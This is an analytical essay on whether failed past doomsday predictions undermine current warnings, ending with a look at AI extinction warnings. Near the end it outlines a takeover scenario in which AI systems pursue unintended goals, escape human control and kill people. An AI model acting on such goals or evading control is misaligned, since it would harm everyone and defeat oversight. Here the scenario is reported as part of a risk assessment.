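The swine flu case is easy to classify because it can be compared with countries that went unprotected, which are hard to find for Y2K. Most other countries vaccinated almost nobody against swine flu, and they had no epidemic.

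Hansen and Tickner sorted the other 84 of the 88 cases into several groups. In some, the danger was real. In others, scientists still disagreed, governments had never acted on the warning, or the dispute was about whether a regulation had replaced one risk with another. The 84 warnings therefore can't all be counted as correct. A warning that everyone ignored and that did not come true, like Ehrlich's, would not count as a false alarm by their definition, although most people would call it one.

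Four in 88 is also not the rate at which warnings in general turn out to be false, because critics picked these cases for looking like false alarms and nobody has a list of all the warnings experts have ever given. The two researchers also favour precaution, and classifying the cases took a good deal of judgement. Still, it is striking that so few of the critics' own examples proved to be false alarms.

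Another limit of the review matters more for predictions of doom. Hansen and Tickner asked whether a danger existed, not whether people had exaggerated it. They would count a computer fault that could have stopped wages and closed a stock exchange as a real risk, even if the person warning about it had said that civilisation would fall.

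## What a record of failed predictions can prove

Suppose a sceptic could list 20 clear predictions of human extinction by dates that have passed, far more than specialists have made. How much those failures tell us about the next warning would depend largely on how confident the forecasters were.

### Twenty failed warnings

If each forecaster had given extinction a 50 percent chance, and all of them had been right about the odds, humanity's survival would have been like winning 20 coin tosses in a row, which has a chance of 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. It is much easier to believe that the forecasters were wrong about the odds. But if each of them had said 5 percent, the chance of surviving all 20 dangers would have been 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent, so survival would not have been very surprising.

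A listener might at first think it equally likely that these forecasters know the true odds and that they are worrying about nothing. If *s* is the chance of surviving all 20 dangers under the forecasters' odds, the listener's trust in the forecasters should fall from 50 percent to *s* / (1 + *s*) once humanity has survived them all.

| Chance of extinction in each warning | Chance of surviving all 20 | Trust left in the forecasters |
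|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 1% | 82% | 45% |

So the failed predictions count heavily against people who were certain of disaster, but only slightly against people who warned of a 1 percent risk. One failure is enough to discredit someone who, like Guy McPherson, left no room for doubt. The calculation assumes that the 20 dangers were independent and that nobody averted any of them.

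A sceptic can't use the same 20 failures to show that the next risk is tiny. The sceptic would need about 3,000 failures to show from the record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that such warnings carry a risk below 1 in 1,000. People may have excellent reasons to think a particular danger is smaller than that, but they have to come from knowing how the danger works.

A record of ordinary forecasts is also nearly useless for identifying people who exaggerate small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully. The other never reports less than 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under one common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts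 before the faithful one was 95 percent likely to score better, and under another, about a trillion. For the same reason, such a record can't show that a warning of a 1 percent risk was right.

### When the same people keep warning

Some failed warnings come from people who repeat themselves as a danger grows. Scott Alexander defends such people in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, then says the same about 250 and 500, but the patient takes each dose without harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

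Alexander's arithmetic is similar to the table's. If a listener starts with 50 percent trust in someone who warns of a 2 percent chance of disaster, three such warnings that don't come true reduce that trust to 48.5 percent. If the stated chance were 90 percent, trust would fall to about 0.1 percent. He accepts that a pundit who predicts a dictatorship before every election should lose credibility, because that danger does not necessarily grow from one election to the next.

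He compares AI to the drug because AI systems keep getting more powerful. But any drug will kill at a high enough dose, and sceptics dispute that a powerful enough AI would. If nobody knew whether a deadly dose existed, each safe dose would be some evidence that the drug was harmless. Still, the example shows that a warning that "this might be the dangerous one" hasn't failed just because that one turned out to be safe.

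### Which earlier warnings to count

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The track-record argument also depends on a reference class, and its conclusion changes with the class chosen.

A sceptic could count every fear about a new technology, but there are a huge number of these fears and their record is mixed. Victorian doctors were wrong about railway madness, but people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Nearly all of these cases concern illness, accidents or social change, so even a complete count would show how often technology does harm, not how often it threatens all of humanity.

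Another possibility is to count every prediction of the end of the world, religious or secular. There have been a great many, and every one whose date has passed has failed. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, includes warnings about AI in this group. It argues that anyone who predicts the end must show how their prediction differs from the earlier ones and why that makes it credible. In the student's view, climate scientists meet this standard because their earlier forecasts came true and they don't expect history to end suddenly.

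Failed predictions prove little about whether a scientific warning is right. A preacher who calculates the date of the Second Coming from scripture and a physicist who calculates the effect of a bomb use such different methods that the preacher's mistakes are almost no evidence that the physicist is mistaken.

A third choice is to count only extinction claims that many relevant specialists supported. *Memetic Judo #1*, a blog post on how to answer the track-record argument, includes a list of doomsday claims with expert support, which Will Petillo wrote from memory. The list contains overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo considers the overpopulation claim false, though hardly a doomsday prediction. Petillo considers the other three real threats to human existence that people averted, at least for now.

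This is too generous to the warnings, because specialists on ozone and climate mostly forecast serious harm rather than extinction. The class of warnings most like a serious warning about AI therefore contains roughly one case, nuclear war, and nobody has tested it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no useful reference class. They raise this objection against people who estimate its probability, but it applies equally to sceptics who dismiss the risk because of Y2K.

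Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several classes anyway. He wanted a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. These are his weighted averages:

| What he compared AI with | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| A newly intelligent species driving others extinct | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
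| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that a range is still a useful starting point.

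The row on earlier inventions is a version of the track-record argument, and its risk estimate is above zero. He started from a standard statistical assumption for cases where little is known. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next invention a risk of 0.5 / (*n* + 1), which is 2.4 percent for 20 inventions. His own results ranged from 0.6 to 6 percent, depending on whether he counted individual inventions or broad categories. He acknowledges that these numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

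### Alexander and the coffee argument

Alexander has also tried to work out why anyone finds the track-record argument convincing. He started with a version based on a single case, that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because some fool once denied that halibut are fish.

He looked for a sensible principle behind the argument. People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might mean that the world has never ended, but the predictions about overpopulation and global cooling were of mass death, which has happened, for instance in the Black Death and the Second World War.

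Perhaps the coffee story proves only that a warning can be wrong, in which case it refutes only people who are certain of doom. Or it might remind listeners of many other false alarms. Alexander replied that he could remind them of many dangers people ignored, and that nobody has shown whether false alarms or ignored dangers are more common.

He also considered whether the story might be one small piece of evidence among many. It would be if the speaker had drawn it at random from all past fears, but if the speaker went looking for a false alarm, the story shows only that at least one exists, which everyone already knew.

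Alexander noticed that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But it is no better evidence that superhuman AI is possible than mistaken fears about coffee are that AI is safe.

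### A tendency to expect doom

Alexander ended his essay baffled, but sceptics have a better argument than the one about coffee. If people have always predicted the end of the world, whatever the circumstances, they would probably be predicting it now even if there were no danger, so a new warning would be weak evidence of danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 new technology in 100 could cause extinction, and that specialists would warn about such a technology 90 percent of the time. If they also raised the alarm over 3 percent of harmless technologies, there would be a 23 percent chance that a technology they warned about was dangerous. If they raised it over 30 percent of harmless ones, the chance would be only 3 percent.

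This is a good reason to trust warnings less. But even if specialists warned about every technology, dangerous or not, their warnings would just be worthless as evidence, and the listener's estimate would return to 1 percent, the figure before anyone spoke. It would not fall lower, because a tendency to expect doom doesn't make the technology any safer.

Sceptics can point to some evidence of such a tendency. The student essay draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who found that popular books on AI and robotics share a pattern with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, history ends, a new world begins, and people receive perfect new bodies, which are virtual in the AI version. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a more ordinary cause. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and from there it is easy to believe the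 change will be for the worse.

The resemblance to religion is weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern Geraci found is largely hopeful, and it does not fit a forecast in which everyone dies and nobody is saved. Ryan Briggs has also compared AI warnings with messianic prophecy. In the discussion below *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to his argument, he said that one reader's explanation deserved more attention. Under that explanation, the danger is real but so strange that people fall back on familiar stories to describe it.

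The cases of railways, electricity and Y2K suggest that prophets, journalists and the public are much more prone to predicting catastrophe than specialists are. If specialists often forecast human extinction, sceptics should be able to name more examples.

People also have the opposite habit of ignoring dangers. Alexander illustrated this with a story, retold in *Rock is Strong*, about a security guard in a dull building. The noises the guard hears are almost always the wind, and burglars come perhaps once in a decade or two. A guard who stopped checking would be right almost every night but would miss the burglars when they came.

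### Nobody can look back on an extinction

Failed predictions of extinction are also hard to learn from because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that people are bound to underestimate the danger, and that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), in which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom were concerned mainly with natural disasters. They imagined an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity only a 10 percent chance of survival. Out of 1,000 Earths, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 Earths without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 Earths with people, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. People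 who judged the danger from their own history would put the chance of an eruption at about 9 percent instead of 50, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

The error is larger for deadlier disasters. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that, for events that would certainly kill everyone, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They applied this to the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders. If a collision could make empty space collapse, no observer would have survived the first collapse. On this view, the table of 20 failed warnings is also useless, because every observer would find 20 survivals, whatever the odds had been.

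### The case against the anthropic shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that survivors of a dangerous past will tend to find few disasters in their records. But long survival is also evidence that the past was not very dangerous, and he shows that the two effects cancel out, so the frequency of disasters in the record is a fair estimate of the risk.

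To see how they cancel, imagine 100,000 dangerous planets, where a volcano erupts in half of all periods, and 100,000 calm ones, where it erupts in 1 period out of 11. As before, each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. After ten periods the planets look like this:

| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets with people left | 253 | 42,588 |
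| Of these, planets with exactly one eruption in their past | 98 | 3,855 |

People who find just one eruption in their planet's past are about 39 times as likely to live on a calm planet as on a dangerous one, because so few dangerous planets still have people. This is true even though 39 percent of the surviving dangerous planets have just one eruption on record, compared with 9 percent of the calm ones.

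Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who could have watched everyone on Earth die. She sees that humanity has survived for a long time and reasonably concludes that the Earth is fairly safe. Thomas sees no reason why Jack, an Earthling with the same facts, should reach a different conclusion just because he could not have observed his own extinction.

Evidence from survivors is sometimes misleading. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's position needs to be worked out in detail, and that people have been too quick to assume it resembles that of the centenarians.

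Toby Crisford had raised a similar objection two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Surviving the first round is evidence that you have the safer gun, and so a reason to keep the same gun for a second round. A player who plans to keep it has about a 50 percent chance of living through both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch.

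Philosophers have not settled the matter. Thomas admits that his conclusion depends on how people should reason about chance events that affect how many people ever exist, which is disputed. Crisford could justify the anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that we should think of ourselves as a random sample of observers at the same stage of history. He found the second assumption arbitrary.

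The critics are probably right, in which case humanity's survival counts against people who confidently predicted extinction, just as the first table implies. Even if the critics are wrong, the shadow applies only to predictions of extinction. Many people survive famines, depressions and the fall of governments, so those who wrongly predicted such events don't have this excuse.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

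People can also learn about the risk of extinction from disasters that humanity survived. If deadly disasters were common and humanity had merely been lucky, the record should contain some narrow escapes. Ćirković and colleagues suggest one, the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive. Later archaeological finds have made such a severe population drop less likely. A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* objected that scientists know of few or no other near-extinctions of humanity, which would be surprising if the natural risk were high.

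Asteroid impacts are the best example of a risk that can be estimated from smaller events. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often a much larger one should strike. Craters on the Moon and other planets provide a check that does not depend on anyone on Earth having survived, though they are hard to date. For exploding stars, astronomers can check how often they occur by observing other galaxies.

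With human technology, small events mostly reveal which safeguards fail. In 1979, for example, a false alarm caused by a training tape exposed a weakness in the American warning system and showed the value of checking the raw satellite data. We can learn from such events how a catastrophe might begin, but not whether anyone would survive it.

People also can't always estimate the chance of a large accident from the frequency of small ones. It can work for asteroids, because a big asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance of an AI system killing eight billion people from the frequency of accidents so far, and called the fit tenuous and poor. A car that brakes too late and an AI system that deliberately sets out to seize power would fail for different reasons, so even an exact count of such crashes would be of little use in estimating the chance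 of a takeover.

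## Tests that separate credible warnings from overstated ones

Past failures prove little about a new danger, so anyone who wants to judge a new warning has to look closely at the warning itself. Eight questions help:

1. Is the stated outcome extinction, or something less? A forecast of extinction needs much more evidence than a forecast of famine.
2. Does evidence support every link in the chain? Proof that computers will misread a date is not proof that people will riot.
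3. Do the specialists on each link agree? A single expert may be mistaken, and an expert on one link may be an amateur on the next.
4. Have independent bodies assessed the claim? Outsiders can catch mistakes that the original researchers overlooked or would rather not find.
5. Does the warning predict earlier signs that people can check? Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction after it comes true.
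6. Do the forecasters change their forecast as evidence arrives? If they would say the same thing whatever happened, their forecast doesn't depend on the evidence.
7. What do the people who warn of the danger, and the people who deny it, stand to gain? Both may have reasons to shade the truth.
8. Is there a known remedy, and is anyone applying it? If so, the disaster may never come even though the warning was right.

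### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

The best-known published criteria are in *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy. They studied experts whose accurate warnings people ignored, and called them Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. One, Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, modelled hurricane floods and warned that the levees around New Orleans could not withstand a storm as powerful as Katrina. Another, a Boston accountant, warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

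Clarke and Eddy drew up a "Cassandra Coefficient" from these cases. Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that it covers the warning, the person giving it, the decision-makers and the critics. Garber (2017), who reviews their book in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors and notes that Clarke and Eddy leave an analyst to judge how much weight each one gets.

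Many of the factors help explain why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true. For example, the predicted event may never have happened before, officials may be busy with other problems, or the expert may be unpleasant. All of this could also be true of a crank. Other factors are more useful, such as whether the person has proven technical expertise and relies on data. According to MIT News, Clarke told an audience that real Cassandras show their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake.

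An investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor applied the factors to the warnings about Madoff. In *Book review* (2018), the accountant scores high but the warning itself scores low, so the blogger would have given it fairly low priority. The blogger's main objection is that thousands of competent people claim something is wrong with one company or another, and most are mistaken. Clarke and Eddy chose mainly warnings that came true and wrote little about failed warnings such as Y2K, so they had no comparison group to show whether false warnings have the same features. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette made a similar point, that someone who predicted a slump in every major city would be right about a few of them.

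### Mazur's 31 health scares

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list. Using about thirty years of further research, he judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false.

The best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference, so sensational headlines are not a reason to dismiss a warning.

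These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson was not a research scientist at an institution, and she published *Silent Spring*, her book warning about the pesticide DDT, soon after two other famous scares, but she was right that DDT harmed wildlife. Mazur's sample was also small and contained no predictions of collapse or extinction.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing forecasts about politics and world affairs. He collected 28,000 of them from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). The experts gave probabilities, which he scored against what happened.

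The experts Philip Tetlock studied were too confident. He said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events they considered 90 percent likely happened only about 70 percent of the time. As a group, they barely beat random guessing and were less accurate than simple formulas that extended past trends. But Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they did far better than a group of undergraduates.

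Education, experience and access to secret information made no clear difference to accuracy, and the more famous experts did slightly worse. How experts thought mattered more. Tetlock called them "hedgehogs" if they explained everything with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and held them loosely. On a scale where higher is better, Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores of 0.015 for foxes, -0.01 for random guessing and -0.025 for hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did even worse in their own fields than outside them.

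This is the best evidence that it is worth asking whether forecasters revise their views. It also helps explain why the public hears so many predictions of doom. Tetlock imagines a television producer picking an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a coup over one who thinks that things will probably stay the same.

Tetlock's results are less relevant to a chemist who can measure a reaction in a laboratory. They cast the most doubt on the later steps in a chain of reasoning, where someone has to predict what governments and crowds will do.

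They also don't show whose estimate of extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on these short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was.

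The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. For a kilogram of the hydrogen in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

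### Burden of proof, reviewers and money

Specialists who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether evidence supports a link, because they have different ideas about what they need to prove. Martin saw this in the dispute over supersonic aircraft. Harold Johnston wrote that the burden of proof should fall on people who wanted to add nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere, so he needed to show only that serious ozone loss was possible. Goldsmith and colleagues seemed to assume that they needed to show only that it was unlikely. Even if both sides had accepted the same small probability, Johnston would have called it significant and his opponents would have called it negligible. A useful test is therefore whether researchers have shown only that a step could happen or that it probably would.

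Martin also noticed that the United States was about to cancel its supersonic airliner when Johnston did his research, while Britain had already spent heavily on Concorde when Goldsmith's British team published theirs. He thought such circumstances could affect what scientists look for and how much evidence they consider enough, but he did not accuse either side of dishonesty.

Reviewers may not be independent either. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to how physicists judged the safety of particle colliders. The people in charge of a collider chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists used their own standards for how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable. They were experts on particles, but not on risk or public policy, and the public might have accepted less risk.

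Money can influence both those who warn of a danger and those who deny it. Larry Seltzer, in eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005), blamed much of the exaggeration about Y2K on consulting fees, but admitted that many experienced people with nothing to gain had sincerely believed in the danger. Companies that deny a danger may have far more at stake. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how the tobacco industry manipulated research to cast doubt on the harm from second-hand smoke. It also reports that studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, seem to reach very different results depending on whether industry paid for them. Financial interests are a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but they can't show which side is right.

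### When scientists understate a danger

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists understate more often than they exaggerate, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". They used several earlier studies to compare the IPCC's forecasts with what had happened, and interviewed scientists who had worked on official assessments. Sceptics often assume instead that scientists exaggerate to win attention and funding.

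Sea level was their clearest example. In 2001 the IPCC forecast an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 the IPCC forecast a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The panel knew that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models predicted, but it could not calculate how much faster the ice might flow in future, so it left any acceleration out of the forecast. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres.

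Brysse and colleagues think scientists are more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real danger. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually mild and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after a very cold winter, the Arctic lost about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

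Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports. Political pressure may be only part of the reason. Brysse and colleagues point out that many geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry or government cared about the answer.

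The evidence for a general bias is weaker than these stories suggest. Several of the studies used much the same data, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated both the warming and the rise in sea level. Brysse and colleagues also counted the rapid growth of emissions as a sign that forecasts were too low, but that growth has since slowed, and the highest emissions scenarios now look implausible. Temperature forecasts have been about right overall.

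Still, their work gives good reason not to treat official caution as proof of safety. They suspect the tendency is stronger in groups, because a panel has to agree on its wording and may leave out extreme possibilities. An independent review could therefore understate a danger. But the mistakes they found were in estimates of things like sea level, and correcting those estimates would not produce a forecast of human extinction.

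### Six warnings compared

The tests work best on warnings that experts have studied for a long time. Nuclear winter is the hardest of the six warnings below to judge because the uncertainties compound from each step of the causal chain to the next, as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concludes.

| Warning | Evidence for every link? | Did specialists agree? | Independent review | Early signs | Did forecasters revise? | Judgement and main reason |
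|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K: collapse | No | No, only a minority expected it | Senate committee had no data suggesting it | Failures did not multiply during 1999 | Some did | Overstated: nobody showed that failures would outlast people's ability to cope |
| Ozone: serious harm | Strong for skin cancer, weaker for food | Not at first | National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976 | Unclear until 1985 | Yes | Credible: laboratory chemistry supported it before anyone could detect the damage |
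| Climate: serious harm | Yes, for many kinds of harm | Yes | IPCC agrees | Temperatures rose about as forecast | Yes | Credible: the warming came, and some harm has begun |
| Climate: extinction | No | No | IPCC does not project it | McPherson's date passed | Lovelock did; McPherson moved his date | Overstated as a forecast: the known routes leave survivors unless something else goes wrong |
| Nuclear winter: mass famine, with extinction as a worst case | Disputed, especially for soot | No | National Academies found large uncertainties | Few are possible without a war | Yes, in both directions | Famine plausible, extinction unsupported: too little is known about smoke from burning cities |
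| Ehrlich: famines in the 1970s | No | No | None known that supported his dates | Harvests rose | Very little | Overstated: he ruled out a remedy that was already working |

The table leaves out financial interests because they do little to separate these cases. Consultants profited from Y2K and chemical companies profited from CFCs, but the Y2K warning was overstated and the CFC warning was sound. Whether a danger has a remedy doesn't show whether it is real either. A remedy matters only for interpreting why a predicted harm didn't happen, as with the ozone layer.

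Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, was bad at revising his claims, though not quite as bad as his critics suggest. In 1980 he accepted a bet with the economist Julian Simon to test his predictions about scarce resources. He lost, and in 1990 he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*. In 2009 he said that perhaps the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* was that it had been "much too optimistic". He never gave up his conclusion, but Population Connection, which is sympathetic to him, says he readily admitted that the Green Revolution had proved his assumptions about farming wrong.

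Paul Ehrlich forecast that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Even in the 2010s, famines killed about 1.1 million people over the decade, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026).

### Where the tests fail

The tests would have made Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina look unconvincing in December 1973, even though they were right. Only a few people knew about their calculations, no official body had reviewed them, and nobody had observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer.

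The swine flu alarm of 1976 would have looked much better. Twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey had fallen ill, and one had died, from a virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. New strains of flu had always led to major epidemics. Most members of the government's expert committee on vaccines favoured vaccinating the whole country as soon as possible, but the epidemic never came.

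One of the tests might have helped. When the committee met in March, it had little new information about the outbreak. A member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the minutes show no real discussion of the idea. Hansen and Tickner found few similarities between this case and the three other false alarms they confirmed, which suggests no short list of tests would catch them all.

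It is also easy to invent tests that fit cases whose outcomes are already known. If someone answered a yes-or-no question at random for six warnings, the answers would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the correct judgement on all six. With 50 such questions, the chance that at least one would match all six is about 54 percent. The eight tests are better than random questions because there are independent reasons for them, but their success on six cases is very little evidence that they work.

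Researchers disagree about which old warnings were false. The original version of Hansen and Tickner's study found only four false alarms in 88 cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the study counted some risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He wrote that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria.

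Only some of the eight questions measure credibility. Even the first forecasters to notice a danger can state the outcome precisely, name signs that would prove them wrong and change their minds when the evidence changes. These habits are a reasonable guide to how far to trust them. Evidence for every link, agreement among specialists and an independent review take years of work by many people, so they depend largely on how mature the science is. A warning about a new danger will usually fail these three tests, whether or not the danger is real.

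A lack of agreement among researchers is stronger evidence against a warning when they have had time to study it. Physicists studied for decades whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the case for it weakened as they learned more. In 1973, chemists had barely begun to study CFCs, so the lack of agreement was mainly a reason to do more research. Nuclear winter is harder to judge because scientists have studied it for more than forty years but still can't do the experiment they need most.

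## AI extinction warnings under the same tests

The AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so the science of their dangers is far from mature. The tests can still show which parts of the warning have supporting evidence.

### What AI experts assert

Many AI experts speak of human extinction, unlike most specialists on Y2K, ozone or the climate. In May 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The statement, quoted in The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date or probability, so both people who put the risk at 1 in 100 and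 people who were certain of extinction could sign it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional warning, and "it" means superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, does not mention extinction. Its signatories saw a "real risk" that AI would develop too fast for people to understand or control it, and they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow it down.

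The bluntest warnings came that September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from researchers who agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability for literal extinction.

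The first test is whether the stated outcome is extinction, and the answer depends on the person:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom" |
| Paul Christiano, in 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, in 2023 | 20% | Most people die within those ten years |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
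| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom" |

Christiano is a leading alignment researcher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only his 46 percent estimate alongside other people's estimates of extinction, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although extinction is a stronger claim than loss of control.

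Few of these people expect extinction. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance still thinks humanity will probably survive. Yudkowsky does expect extinction, and so does a researcher who wrote in a January 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future that it could be more likely than not.

### From capable systems to extinction

The usual argument has four steps. Companies build AI systems that can do almost everything people can, and these systems help to build better ones. Some of the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. People permanently lose control of them. The systems then kill everyone, either to stop people from interfering or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. Fortune (2026) reports that a central concern of researchers at AI companies is how the first two steps interact, because each generation of AI might build the next faster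 than people could on their own while pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

The evidence is strongest for growing capability. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks with answers a computer can check, so the results are weaker evidence about a model's ability to run a factory or deceive a government.

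Some evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. In another report that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That is well short of the feared explosion, in which progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median researcher surveyed in 2023 gave about an even chance that the argument for such an explosion was broadly correct.

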